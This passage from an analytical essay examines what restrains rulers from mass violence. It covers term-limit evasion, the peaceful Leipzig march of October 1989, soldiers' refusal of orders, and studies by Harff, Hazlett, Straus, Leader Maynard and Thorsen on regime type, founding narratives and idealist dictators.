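Leaders still use most of these methods. Russia amended its constitution in 2020 to disregard Putin's previous terms, so he can stay in office until 2036. Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire argued that a new constitution had reset his term count, and won a third term in 2020 and a fourth in 2025. In El Salvador, judges whom Nayib Bukele's allies had appointed let him run for a second consecutive term in 2024, and the legislature abolished the limit in July 2025. Togo adopted a constitution in 2024 that moved executive power to a post with no term limit, and Faure Gnassingbé, president since 2005, took that post the following year.

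Other presidents left on time, including Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger in 2021, Nana Akufo-Addo of Ghana in 2025 and Xiomara Castro of Honduras in January 2026. But in February 2024, President Macky Sall of Senegal postponed that month's election, a delay that would have kept him in office well past the end of his term. The Constitutional Council annulled the postponement, and Sall held the election in March and left in April. A court can therefore stop a president, although this one ruled while protesters were in the streets and foreign governments were objecting.

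The United States constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029, so the limit has not yet been tested in his case. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) describes the "Trump 2028" merchandise that his company released and his statements suggesting openness to a third term. Versteeg and colleagues did not count similar jokes from his first term as an attempt, because they looked for concrete steps such as a bill or a court case.

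These recent cases show that a term limit seldom holds unless someone protests or rules against the president, and a protest can succeed only if soldiers and police do not crush it. Because the cases are only a selection, they cannot show whether evasion has become more common.

### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

East Germany had no free courts or elections that could restrain its leader, Erich Honecker. Moscow had decided not to intervene, but Honecker still had his own army, police and secret police (the Stasi). East German officials therefore largely determined whether the demonstration in Leipzig on 9 October ended in a massacre.

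Before the Leipzig demonstration on 9 October 1989, the authorities assembled 8,000 men and told hospitals to prepare beds, according to research by the historian Mary Elise Sarotte that Timothy Garton Ash cited in The New York Review of Books in 2009. A militia commander had threatened in the local newspaper to use weapons. According to *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)*, from German History in Documents and Images, it is still unclear whether a special order to shoot existed, but Honecker had signed a secret order on 26 September that hostile actions "should be prevented offensively". The party also planned to send 5,000 loyal members and trade unionists into the city centre on the afternoon of 9 October, according to a coded telex that the writer Reinhard Bernhof quotes in *Leipziger Protokoll*.

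That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur invited three local party officials to his home. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reports that he warned them of civil war if the police fired. By 4.30 p.m. they had agreed on a statement promising dialogue and asking for calm. Local radio broadcast it, and clergy read it out in the churches. Roberts (1991), in *Civil Resistance in the East European and Soviet Revolutions*, thinks this appeal probably prevented violence. Dresden had set a precedent the day before, when 30,000 marchers went home after officials agreed to meet a delegation.

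About 70,000 people then marched around the ring road chanting "No violence". Police had planned to break up the march at the main station, but they had not expected so many people. *October 9, 1989*, by the Museum in der Runden Ecke in Leipzig's former Stasi headquarters, says that the city's police chief suggested a retreat and that Honecker could not be reached. The chronology at Chronik der Mauer adds that at 6.35 p.m. the police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, obtained a decision from the interior minister in Berlin, Friedrich Dickel, that the police should now only protect themselves. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party leader, ordered them to take no action unless the crowd attacked people or buildings. He also telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask whether to disperse the march, but by then the police were already letting it pass. Krenz's supporters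 later credited him with the peaceful outcome.

The decision therefore originated locally, but Straßenburg got his minister's permission, and nobody is known to have disobeyed an order to fire. The officials in Leipzig seem to have doubted that force would work and to have been reluctant to take responsibility for it. A smaller crowd might have fared worse, since police in several East German cities had beaten demonstrators two days earlier. Garton Ash thinks the killings in Beijing that June are one reason Europe had no massacre of its own, because they made both communist reformers and their opponents try harder to avoid one.

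### When soldiers refuse

Roberts discusses the old idea that every government, even a totalitarian one, collapses without the cooperation of the people it rules. He thinks the events of 1989 support this idea up to a point, but he also lists failures such as Burma in 1988 and China in 1989, where soldiers shot unarmed crowds and the government survived.

A soldier deciding whether to obey has to guess what other soldiers will do. If he refuses alone, he may go to prison or be shot, but if his whole regiment refuses, nobody may be able to punish it. Refusal therefore tends to spread quickly or not at all. Romanian soldiers fired on demonstrators in Timișoara on 17 December 1989, and the army changed sides on 22 December, after huge crowds had filled Bucharest and the defence minister had died. The soldiers more likely switched because they now expected the regime to fall and did not want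 to be on the losing side than because they had become kinder.

Soldiers are also less willing to shoot people who resemble them and do not threaten them. Many of the men waiting in Leipzig were conscripts or members of factory militias, who could have had friends or relatives in the crowd. If the marchers had thrown stones or carried weapons, officers could have described them as an enemy much more easily.

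Rulers can often get around a subordinate's refusal by giving the order to someone else. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army based near Beijing, refused to lead it against the protesters there. A court martial sent him to prison for five years, and his troops entered the city under other officers. His refusal was brave, but it didn't stop the massacre, because the government could replace him and most of his colleagues obeyed.

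Subordinates who are free to refuse may still kill. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland told his roughly 500 men that they had to shoot the Jews in the town of Józefów. He offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found that about a dozen accepted at once. Others dropped out during the day, but the battalion killed about 1,500 people. Browning thought that conformity explained much of this, since a man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades and looked weak in front of them.

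A ruler's need for subordinates therefore restrains him only if many of them object and expect others to object too. This safeguard would disappear if machines could carry out his orders.

### Regime type and the risk of genocide

If institutions restrain rulers, governments with more checks on their power should commit fewer mass killings when they face similar crises. Harff (2003) tested this in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* with 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or politicide, her term for the mass murder of political groups, began during 35 of them. She set no minimum number of deaths and included some killings by rebels, so her cases do not exactly match the definition of mass violence. One case, for example, involved the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran.

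Harff found six conditions that raised the risk of genocide. The odds were 3.4 times as high in autocracies as in full or partial democracies. They were 2.55 times as high if the rulers had an exclusionary ideology, meaning a belief system that justified persecuting or eliminating certain groups. The other conditions were an earlier genocide, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, little foreign trade and recent upheaval.

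Odds ratios can make a risk sound larger than it is. In Harff's model, a country in crisis had a 2.8% chance of genocide if none of the six conditions were present, about 9% if autocracy was the only one, and 90% if all six were present. (Her text says that autocracy raises the risk by nine points, but her odds ratio implies a rise to 9%.) Autocracy therefore roughly triples a small risk, and it is most dangerous in combination with the other conditions. Few full democracies were in the comparison because they rarely had crises of this kind, and avoiding such crises may be the greater benefit of stable democratic institutions.

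Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found a flaw in the timing of Harff's data. She had measured conditions in the year before the killing for crises that led to genocide, but around the start of the crisis for those that did not. Hazlett instead used the year before each crisis began, which left 124 cases. Earlier genocide and a minority elite no longer reliably predicted genocide. Autocracy and exclusionary ideology still did, and their odds ratios rose to about 5.8 and 3.7 when he dropped the other two conditions.

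Hazlett also built his own forecasting model, which included both regime type and a direct measure of the limits on a ruler's power. With regime type held constant, tighter limits were associated with a higher risk of genocide, the opposite of what he had expected. The two measures overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate, and he warned against reading causes into the model. But the result does not support a simple rule that every additional check makes a government safer.

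Other studies disagree about how much regime type matters. Krain's *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (1997) concludes that openings for violence, above all civil war, predict genocide better than the concentration of power does. Wayman and Tago's *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949–87* (2010) used two lists of killings and found that regime type generally predicted democide, a broad category of murder by governments, but had no significant effect on genocide and politicide. The link between autocracy and mass killing is plausible and often appears in the data, but its strength depends on what researchers count. Ideology predicts genocide alongside regime type in both Harff's and Hazlett's results, so institutions cannot be the whole explanation.

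### Whether institutions cause restraint or only record it

Leaders help make the institutions that are supposed to restrain them. The American presidential term limit began as a custom after Washington refused a third term, and it became law only in 1951, after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections.

Strong leaders can also dismantle an institution. In 2016 Bolivian voters rejected an amendment that would have let President Evo Morales run again, but in 2017, when he controlled the government, the constitutional court allowed him to run. In 2023, four years after he fell from power, the same court ruled that presidents had no right to indefinite re-election. Both rulings followed the balance of power at the time, so they are weak evidence about whether a court could have restrained him.

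The same doubt applies to presidents who leave on time. Some would have left office anyway, and others left because their parties were too divided or their armies too independent to keep them there. The written limit would then be a sign that power was already spread out, and adding one to the constitution of a country with a dominant ruler would achieve little.

The failed attempts are the best answer to this objection. About 20 of the 60 attempts that Versteeg and colleagues counted failed. In most of these cases, the president wanted to stay but had to leave, so modesty cannot explain his departure. The count leaves out Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who first took power in a coup. He later admitted that he had wanted to overstay but never tried because he knew he would fail. Because the count omits presidents whom term limits deterred in this way, it probably understates how well the limits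 work.

Rawlings was deterred by the resistance he expected, not by the text of the constitution. But the text may have made that resistance more likely, because people could tell from it when to object. Where people are too frightened or divided to resist, a president can break the rule with little risk. Even determined resistance can fail. In Burundi, Pierre Nkurunziza announced a third-term bid in 2015 and the constitutional court approved it. The dispute over the term limit brought crowds into the streets, and in May it led part of the army to attempt a coup. Too few soldiers turned against him, and loyal troops defeated the coup within about two days. His forces killed hundreds of people, and he stayed in power.

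### Killing people who have no vote

Democratic institutions protect people who can use them, but having a vote is not always enough. In July 1989, Sri Lanka's elected government gave its army unrestricted authority to destroy the JVP, a Marxist movement that was leading an uprising. Death squads killed young men across the poor rural areas that supported the movement. Harff estimates that 13,000 to 30,000 people died in about half a year, and calls it a very rare case of mass murder by a democracy in recent times. The victims were citizens who could vote, and they belonged to the country's largest ethnic group.

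Democracies have a worse record with people outside the electorate. Harff assigns killings to the country where they took place and leaves out colonies, which makes democracies look safer than they were. Her entry for Algeria begins in July 1962, the month of independence, so it omits the preceding war, in which France, a democracy, fought to keep the country and hundreds of thousands of Algerians died. She lists the mass killing in South Vietnam from 1965 to 1975 under that country's name, although the United States armed its government and fought beside it.

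Democracies have carried out some of their largest killings from the air. On one night in March 1945, American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people, most of them civilians. The United States had regular elections, independent courts and a critical press, but these did not prevent the raid. The crews also never had to face the people they killed, whereas the police in Leipzig would have had to.

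Harff acknowledges that nineteenth-century Australia and the United States combined democracy for white people with ideologies that justified destroying indigenous peoples. In California between 1846 and 1873, settlers, militias and soldiers killed at least 9,000 Native people, by the historian Benjamin Madley's count, and the elected legislature paid for many of the militia expeditions. The state had working courts for most of that period, but from 1850 its laws barred Native people from testifying against white defendants.

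## Countries that came close to mass killing and stopped

In nineteenth-century California, elections and courts protected only people whom the powerful already thought belonged. Scott Straus, an American political scientist, has studied how much belonging matters by comparing African countries that committed genocide with others that faced similar dangers and did not. The cases of Gorbachev and Mandela did not settle how far leaders hold back because of their values and how far because killing would do them too much harm, and Straus's comparisons are also relevant to that question.

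### Learning from genocides that did not happen

Genocide scholars have usually built theories from what cases such as Rwanda, Bosnia, the Holocaust and Cambodia have in common. In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2016), a Fletcher Forum of World Affairs interview about his book of the same name, Straus complains that such theories predict far more genocides than occur. Genocide typically happens during a war, for example, but most wars end without one. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, cites research showing that states targeted civilians in a fifth to a third of all wars, and few of those campaigns were genocides.

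Straus's remedy is to also study negative cases, in which genocide did not occur. The informative ones are those where the usual theories would predict genocide, because whatever distinguishes them from cases where it happened may be what prevented it. Peaceful countries with no rebels are of little use for this comparison.

Countries often come close to mass killing and stop. In his introduction to the field, *Fundamentals of Genocide and Mass Atrocity Prevention*, Straus (2016) says that forecasters can narrow the world's 193 countries down to ten or fifteen at serious risk. He adds that some of the most influential models are based on about one event a year worldwide. At that rate, at least nine in ten of the countries on the list will get through the year without a genocide. Harff's risk study included crises that ended without genocide, but its measures were too broad to show how leaders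 decided to stop.

Straus defines genocide as sustained, large-scale violence that aims to destroy a particular group. Governments use most political violence to change how people behave, for instance by punishing a village that helps rebels. In his view, they turn to genocide when they decide they cannot win a group over, change its behaviour or confine it to one area. Mass violence is a broader category, so a country can commit it without committing genocide.

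### The ladder of violence

Straus's article *Retreating from the Brink* (2012) argues that scholars should ask why rulers moderate violence as well as why they escalate it. The process resembles a ladder, with arrests and beatings on the lower rungs, massacres further up, and genocide at the top. At every rung, some forces push a government up, while others hold it in place or pull it back down.

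Straus says that leaders who commit genocide rarely plan it years in advance. They react to lost battles, assassinations, coups and disputed elections, and each reaction makes the next step easier to imagine. A leader who stopped partway may therefore have rejected genocide, or may never have faced another crisis that would have led to it.

Individuals may refrain from violence because they dislike hurting people or have friends and relatives in the threatened group. Churches, businesses and local officials may refuse to cooperate and may calm their communities. National leaders may hold back because they believe in a plural society, fear for the economy, come under pressure from abroad, or lack the soldiers and officials to kill on a large scale.

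Straus thinks individual morals are a weak barrier once a central state has chosen to kill. The state does not need everyone to take part, and it can arm militias of the most willing. Most participants are ordinary members of their society with mixed motives. One man kills to keep his job, another to loot, and another because a neighbour or an official urged him to. Drawing on the psychologist Ervin Staub, Straus also describes how participation changes people. They begin with small harms and come to believe that what they are doing is right, because it is stressful to do one thing and believe another.

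Friendly relations between groups do not reliably prevent mass killing either. Bosnia was the most integrated republic in Yugoslavia, yet it had the country's worst violence of the 1990s. In Rwanda, ethnic divisions eased in the mid-1970s and 1980s, but genocide still took place in 1994.

Local officials can delay a determined government but seldom defeat it. In April 1994 the prefect of Butare, in southern Rwanda, kept most of his area calm for nearly two weeks after the genocide began elsewhere. The government then dismissed him, the interim president came to urge residents to take part, and mass killing began at once.

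Leaders cannot always rely on others to kill for them. In Iran in 1979 and Egypt in 2011, security forces refused to attack civilians or turned on their rulers. For this reason, Leader Maynard finds it somewhat misleading to claim, as the psychologist James Waller has, that groups wanting to commit mass murder never lack willing executioners. Straus also thinks a central government cannot commit genocide alone, because it needs local people to identify the victims and separate them from their neighbours.

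### Rwanda and Côte d'Ivoire

Rwanda in the early 1990s and Côte d'Ivoire ten years later had many of the same problems. In both countries one-party rule had ended around 1990, and the new competition between parties had sharpened ethnic divisions. The prices of their main export crops had fallen in the late 1980s. Both also faced a rebellion by people from a distrusted part of the population. The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), led mainly by exiles from the Tutsi minority, invaded in October 1990. In Côte d'Ivoire, rebels who came mostly from the largely Muslim north seized half the country in September 2002.

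Politicians and journalists in both countries portrayed civilians from these groups as accomplices of the rebels. Both governments had youth militias on their side, and both signed power-sharing agreements that hardliners detested. Both countries had a history of unpunished ethnic killings, though Rwanda's was much longer and bloodier.

On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the Rwandan president's plane. Hardliners took control of the government, and soldiers, militias and local officials killed at least 500,000 people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. In Côte d'Ivoire, forces loyal to President Laurent Gbagbo killed northerners and immigrants several times. According to United Nations investigators, they killed at least 120 people in March 2004 while suppressing a banned march in Abidjan, the largest city. But they did not try to destroy a whole group. The war became a stalemate,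 and a peace agreement in 2007 made the rebel leader prime minister.

Straus traces much of this difference to what he calls founding narratives, which he described in a University of Wisconsin–Madison profile as stories about "what their community is and who should be a full member". Rwanda's first leaders came to power in a revolution that began in 1959 against a Tutsi monarchy, and they presented the republic as the rule of the Hutu majority. Anyone who believed this would see an advancing Tutsi-led army as a threat to the nation as well as the government.

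Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who governed Côte d'Ivoire from independence in 1960 until his death in 1993, praised dialogue, presented the country as a home for many peoples and invited migrants from poorer neighbours to farm there. By 1998 about a quarter of the population was foreign. His successor, Henri Konan Bédié, promoted *ivoirité*, a narrower idea of who was truly Ivorian, and used it to keep a northern rival out of the 1995 election. Houphouët-Boigny's inclusive idea of the nation had therefore already weakened when the war began. But *ivoirité* was less than ten years old, while Rwanda's leaders had been repeating their own exclusionary idea for more than thirty years.

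Ivorian leaders also had an economic reason for restraint. The country grew about 40% of the world's cocoa, and northerners and immigrants, the people a genocide would have targeted, did much of the work on its plantations. Killing them or driving them out would have ruined the harvest and the government's tax income. Straus suggests that mass violence is generally riskier for leaders who depend on manufacturing, tourism or some kinds of farming than for those who depend on oil or minerals, because production of these can continue during a massacre.

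But Rwanda's economy was also vulnerable. It depended on coffee, tea and foreign aid, and output fell by about half in 1994. The prospect of economic ruin did not stop the hardliners, perhaps because they expected to lose the state to the RPF and so had little reason to care about future revenue. As with Gorbachev, how much a material loss matters can depend on the leader.

Other differences between Rwanda and Côte d'Ivoire may have mattered as much as ideas or cocoa. The RPF was a formidable army that went on to win the war, whereas French troops stopped the Ivorian rebels from advancing on Abidjan. The United Nations cut its force in Rwanda from about 2,500 to 270 during the genocide, while thousands of foreign troops stayed in Côte d'Ivoire. Hutu made up about 85% of Rwandans, but no ethnic group in Côte d'Ivoire was a majority, so no leader could claim to rule in the name of one.

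### Senegal, Mali and Sudan

Straus's book *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015) adds Senegal and Mali, which avoided genocide, and Sudan, which did not. It draws on interviews, other scholars' work and a database of presidential speeches from 1960 to 2005. In *Killing Campaigns*, a summary of the research, Straus lists three main influences on leaders' decisions: how threatening they find the war, their founding narrative, and other restraints such as the structure of the economy.

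Separatists in Casamance, in southern Senegal, began a rebellion in 1982 with support mainly from the Diola, a local minority. The army tortured and killed suspected rebels, and several thousand people have died in the conflict from all causes. But successive governments negotiated and did not treat all Diola as enemies. Avoiding mass killing was fairly easy, though, because the rebels never came close to threatening the capital. Senegal's leaders therefore had little reason to attempt anything as drastic and risky as genocide.

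Mali is more informative because its record changed over time. In the 1960s the army crushed a revolt by the Tuareg, a people of the northern desert, and killed civilians and their herds. Soldiers killed Tuareg civilians again when a new revolt began in 1990. The government signed a peace pact in 1992, but more fighting followed, and soldiers and a militia committed more massacres. In 1996 the two sides burned about 3,000 weapons at a ceremony in Timbuktu. Straus uses Mali as an exception to the common finding that past violence predicts worse violence.

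The economy does not explain Mali's restraint well. Mali's cotton and gold came from the south, so mass killing in the northern desert would not have interrupted either, although it might have angered foreign donors. That makes Mali better evidence for the influence of ideas than Côte d'Ivoire. But if founding ideas restrained the government in 1992, they should have restrained it even more in the 1960s, when the founding president, Modibo Keïta, was in power. By 1992 a popular uprising and a coup had removed a dictator, and the weak army was unlikely to win a desert war. Democracy and military weakness could therefore explain the pact as well as a founding narrative.

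Sudan also faced rebels in a remote region, but its governments had long presented the country as Arab and Muslim. In 2003 two rebel groups won important battles in Darfur, in the west. The government responded by bombing and raiding areas where non-Arabs lived. Between 100,000 and 400,000 people died in the attacks or as a result of fleeing their homes. Most of the victims were Muslims, so sharing the rulers' religion did not protect them from being treated as outsiders. The comparison with Mali supports Straus's theory, since Darfur was no more important to Sudan's exports than the desert was to Mali's. But Sudan had fought a brutal war in the south for years without punishing anyone, which may have taught its officers they could get away with massacres.

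### How founders influence their successors

A founding leader can influence decisions made after his death. Schools, party officials and national holidays repeat his account of the nation, and later politicians grow up with it. If that account is inclusive, a president who wants to attack a minority has to explain why he is abandoning what the country is supposed to stand for, and his rivals can accuse him of betraying it. Even a cynical president may therefore find the tradition hard to ignore.

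The tradition also affects how leaders describe rebels. Straus notes that some call them misled brothers and sisters, which implies that they can return to the community, while others describe a whole people as dangerous by nature. He treats such language as a clue to what leaders think, whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour.

Léopold Senghor, Senegal's president from 1960 to 1980, had personal reasons to favour a plural nation. He was a Catholic from the Serer minority in a country that was more than 90 percent Muslim, and he governed with the support of Muslim religious leaders. The rebellion in Casamance began two years after he handed power to his chosen successor, Abdou Diouf, who had to respond to it.

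Neither Senghor nor Houphouët-Boigny was a democrat for most of his time in office. In 1962 Senghor had his prime minister, Mamadou Dia, arrested after a power struggle, and Dia spent about twelve years in prison. Senegal had only one legal party from 1966 to 1974. Senghor later allowed limited competition and left office voluntarily.

Houphouët-Boigny kept a one-party system for thirty years and died in office. In the 1960s he imprisoned many colleagues for plots he later admitted had not existed. In 1970 his army put down a Bété uprising near Gagnoa, in the west. According to some local accounts, thousands died, far more than the government acknowledged, but no reliable count exists. If those accounts are right, he did commit mass violence, and his inclusive founding narrative did not prevent it even during his own rule.

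Both men also took sides in Angola's devastating war. In ADST's oral history *The Ivory Coast's Félix Houphouët-Boigny* (2015), an American diplomat recalls that they supported the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi while the rest of Africa recognised the government he was fighting. The diplomat often met Savimbi at Houphouët-Boigny's home, where the president liked to guide the discussion.

The two founders included many ethnic and religious groups in the nation but gave political opponents much less room. An ideology can include many ethnic groups and still permit mass murder. Indonesia's founding doctrine included hundreds of ethnic groups and several religions, but its army organised the massacres of supposed communists in 1965–66. Similarly, ANC supporters killed political rivals despite the Freedom Charter.

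### Five countries and too many explanations

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of threat, founding ideas, economic structure, state capacity and foreign intervention. In a largely admiring review, *Scott Straus, Making and Unmaking Nations*, Turner (2018) notes that Straus set out to build a theory rather than test one. Testing it would require studying other countries, ideally ones where ideas and economic interests conflict.

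In Côte d'Ivoire, ideas and economic interest both favored restraint, because the migrants whom Houphouët-Boigny welcomed were also the workers his plantations needed. He may have preached openness because it was profitable, or his vision may have come first and led him to build an economy that depended on outsiders, in which case he helped create the economic reason for restraint. Either way, his successors inherited both his ideas and the cocoa economy, so it is impossible to tell from their restraint which mattered more.

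Turner mainly complains that Straus seems to take his interviews with elites at face value. Officials in a country that avoided genocide have an obvious reason to credit their national tradition of tolerance. The speeches are better evidence, since presidents gave many of them before the crises began. But a researcher who already knows which countries had genocides may find exclusion in one president's speeches and overlook it in another's. Straus acknowledges that nationalism is hard to measure and that good data for comparing countries do not exist.

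He nevertheless concludes that in wars of similar intensity, the leaders' vision of the nation determined whether they chose genocide. In another favourable review, *Making and Unmaking Nations*, Staniland (2016) argues more cautiously that genocide has ideological foundations, but that these lead to killing only when the situation gives leaders an incentive to escalate. The evidence fits Staniland's version better. Côte d'Ivoire's leaders were moving towards exclusion when the war started, and foreign troops and the cocoa economy gave them reasons not to go further.

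Two of the three restrained countries later had serious violence. After Gbagbo lost the Ivorian election of November 2010 and refused to leave office, about 3,000 people died in five months. A national inquiry attributed 1,009 summary executions to his forces and 545 to those of the winner, Alassane Ouattara. Straus reasonably distinguishes the logic of this violence from that of extermination, because Gbagbo's forces were trying to keep him in power, not to eliminate northerners. But many of the people they killed were northerners, probably enough to reach the threshold for mass violence.

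In Mali, a new rebellion in 2012 led to a long war involving jihadist groups. In March 2022, Malian soldiers and Russian mercenaries killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura, according to United Nations investigators. Many of the victims were Fulani, an ethnic group that soldiers often associated with the jihadists. The army's other attacks on Fulani civilians probably bring the total above 1,000. Mali's founding narrative has not changed much since the 1990s, so either it has lost its influence or it was never strong enough to prevent mass killing in a war this threatening. Straus's theory allows for the second explanation because it treats threat as a separate cause, but that would mean a founding narrative protects people least under severe threat, when they most need protection.

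### Ideas about security

Leader Maynard agrees with Straus that ideology helps determine whether a crisis ends in mass killing, which he defines as at least 10,000 civilian deaths a year. But he thinks scholars have focused too much on utopian goals and extraordinary hatreds. In his account, the dangerous ideas are extreme versions of ordinary ones about security. The people who hold them, whom he calls hardliners, see civilians as threats, accuse them of serious crimes and deny sharing any identity with them. They also regard killing as tough and dutiful, expect it to bring great benefits, and insist that there is no alternative.

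Leader Maynard tests this account on Stalin's terror, the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, the Guatemalan civil war and the Rwandan genocide. He sees Stalin's terror as mainly an effort to protect the Soviet state from enemies, most of them imaginary, even though it should be the easiest case to explain as an attempt to build a utopia. The terror included a purge that badly weakened the Red Army a few years before the German invasion. Only someone with a very distorted idea of the danger would have thought this made the country safer.

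He also compares the Armenian genocide with cases where no genocide occurred. During the First World War, Ottoman leaders feared that Armenians would side with Russia, although most had not done so. Other European empires had similar fears about their own minorities but did not try to annihilate them, so fear of disloyalty cannot by itself explain the genocide.

If Leader Maynard is right, the pessimistic argument about idealists overstates both the danger of a sincere vision of a better society in itself and the safety of a pragmatic ruler. A leader's beliefs about threats would matter more than the ambition of his vision. But this is easier to show for countries that killed than for countries that stopped. Leader Maynard discusses negative cases but gives none a full case study, and he leaves much of the work on ideology's role in them to future research.

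Rwanda after 1994 suggests that inclusive principles alone may not prevent mass killing. The RPF government rejected ethnic labels and removed them from identity cards. In 1996–97 its army pursued those responsible for the genocide into Zaire, where it and its Congolese allies killed tens of thousands of Hutu, most of them women, children, the elderly and the sick, according to a United Nations inquiry published in 2010. The RPF's leaders may never have believed what they said about unity, or they may have believed it and still seen the refugee camps as a threat, because men who had organised the genocide lived there and launched raids into Rwanda.

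## Are idealist rulers more violent?

Studies of a few countries cannot show whether sincere believers generally make more violent rulers than people who want power for its own sake. Three research projects have compared larger numbers of leaders, and their results seem to conflict. Thorsen found that idealist dictators repress their people slightly less than selfish ones. A team led by the psychologist Michael Mumford found that traits of ideological leadership are associated with more violence. Ebner and Whitehouse expect leaders devoted to a threatened group to kill more people than leaders devoted to themselves, and their first test gave this some support.

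All three could be right. Idealists could be milder than selfish rulers on average and still include the few who kill the most people.

### Judging motives from obituaries

Political scientists who compare dictatorships usually assume that dictators want to stay in power and get rich. Thorsen tested this assumption on 297 dictators who ruled at some time between 1945 and 2008. She read 695 of their obituaries, mostly from major American and British newspapers, and scored each ruler's motives from 0 (clearly selfish) to 3 (clearly idealistic). Any sincere aim for society counted as idealism, so a nationalist, an anti-communist or a believer in economic growth could score as highly as a socialist.

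About 25% of the dictators reached the top category, for which Thorsen required very convincing evidence. Another 44% leaned towards idealism, but their motives were mixed or unclear. These percentages leave out a few rulers who seemed not to want power at all. How the dictators lived and left office also suggests that many were not simply selfish. About 29% had a modest lifestyle, and 7% left office entirely by choice. Another 22% left partly by choice, for instance by accepting an election defeat that they could probably have overturned by force.

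Foreign correspondents who knew the region wrote many of the obituaries. People tend to be kind about the dead, so Thorsen checked 15 randomly chosen dictators against biographies and histories, and found no sign that the obituaries exaggerated idealism. She did all the original scoring herself. When she had a sample of 50 dictators scored again, the new scores mostly matched hers, and she changed some of her scores where they did not.

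A harder problem is that obituary writers know how a dictator treated his people. Thorsen counted a statement that a dictator cared about his people as evidence of idealism, and few journalists would write that about a notorious torturer. Any link between idealism and mildness could therefore come partly from how she measured idealism.

### Sincerity and exclusion pull in opposite directions

Thorsen expected the content of a dictator's ideals to matter as well as his sincerity. In her account, a selfish dictator uses violence when it helps him stay in power and takes fewer resources than the alternatives. He gives no weight to his victims' suffering. An idealist with an inclusive ideology sees that suffering as a loss, so he needs a stronger reason to cause it. An idealist with an exclusionary ideology may keep repressing the excluded group even when his position is safe. She therefore predicted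 that inclusive idealists would repress least and extreme exclusionary idealists most, with selfish dictators in between.

To test this, Thorsen used the political scientist Christopher Fariss's measure of torture, political killing and similar abuses. It combines several sets of human rights data and corrects for the underreporting of abuses in earlier decades. Scores in her data run from about −3 to 3, and higher scores mean less repression. She analysed 2,481 country-years (each is one country in one year) and controlled for how repressive each country was in the year its dictator took power.

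Each step up the idealism scale went with a score 0.116 points higher on the repression scale, where higher scores mean less repression. The standard error was 0.047, so the true figure probably lies between about 0.02 and 0.21. The relationship is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be very weak. Even if the true figure is 0.116, the most idealistic dictators would score only 0.35 points higher than the most selfish, about 6% of the scale's range.

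Dictators who professed more exclusionary ideologies tended to be more repressive. Thorsen scored the ideology each dictator had professed, mainly before or soon after taking power, from 0 (very inclusive) to 3 (very exclusionary). Each one-point increase was associated with a score 0.156 points lower on the repression measure (standard error 0.051), where lower scores mean more repression. Over the whole scale that comes to 0.47 points, more than the 0.35 associated with idealism.

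The two scales were almost unrelated, and putting both in the same model changed little, so adding the figures gives a reasonable rough guide. On that basis, a fully idealistic dictator with a fully exclusionary ideology would be about 0.12 points more repressive than a fully selfish one who professed inclusive ideals. Thorsen's theory implies a larger gap, because exclusionary beliefs should matter most in people who really hold them. She had too few dictators at the extremes to test this.

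The results are less certain on a second measure of violence, from the Varieties of Democracy project, which asks country experts how far governments respect freedom from torture and political killing. On its scale from 0 to 1, each step of idealism went with an improvement of 0.024 and each step of exclusion with a decline of 0.021, both with standard errors of about 0.014. Relative to the length of the scale, these effects are about as large as those on Fariss's measure, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Thorsen suggests that the experts may have underestimated abuses in the more distant past.

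Her finding also depends on how she measured idealism. With her second measure, which recorded only direct statements about motives in the obituaries, the link to lower repression mostly disappeared. It remained only on Fariss's scale among dictators who had ruled for at least five years. The evidence that idealists repress less is therefore fairly fragile, although nothing in these results suggests that they repress more on average.

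### What the averages leave out

The exclusion scale is rough. Thorsen used "somewhat inclusionary" both for dictators who fitted that description and for those whose obituaries gave no clear information, and 55% of the sample received that code. The scale also ignores how many people an ideology excluded, so a ban on a small communist party and a plan to remove a tenth of the population could receive similar scores. The excluded groups in her sample were usually communists or their opponents, and less often ethnic groups.

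Thorsen calls Lee Kuan Yew's ideology inclusive because he wanted all of Singapore to prosper. But Lee also believed in eugenics, and his government gave tax deductions to educated women who had children, in the hope of breeding a more talented generation. A leader whose ideology is called inclusive can therefore see everyone as belonging fully to the future society he imagines without considering them equal in worth.

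Thorsen also compared dictators in all conditions, including those who faced no serious opposition. Idealists seem to have faced fewer emergencies. For each step up the idealism scale, the odds that a major civil war (at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year) would begin under a dictator fell by about a third. This result appeared with both measures of motives, so it is more reliable than the result about repression. It may mean that idealists govern in ways that provoke fewer revolts. But idealists may have been milder partly because their countries were calmer.

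Idealists also tended to have less unchecked power. Thorsen thinks this is because selfish rulers never stop gathering power, whereas idealists turn to their programmes once they feel secure enough. Her results changed little when she controlled for regime type. But dictators in the same type of regime can differ greatly in how much unchecked power they have, so her results are weak evidence about idealists whom nobody could restrain. She argues that motives affect conduct most when a ruler faces few constraints. If so, more power would make inclusive idealists milder and exclusionary ones more violent.

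### Eighty notable leaders

*The sources of leader violence* (Mumford, Espejo and colleagues, 2007) compared 80 historically notable leaders, with violent and non-violent people among both the ideological and the non-ideological leaders. The study used historiometry, which turns historical accounts into numbers for statistical comparison. It examined characteristics of the leaders, their followers, their organisations and the conditions around them.

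They then looked for the combinations of characteristics that best separated the four types of leader, and scored every leader on each combination. Attributes of ideological leadership helped predict how much violence occurred and whether it included what the researchers call institutional and cultural violence. For those two forms, the attributes improved on predictions based only on characteristics linked to violence in leaders generally.

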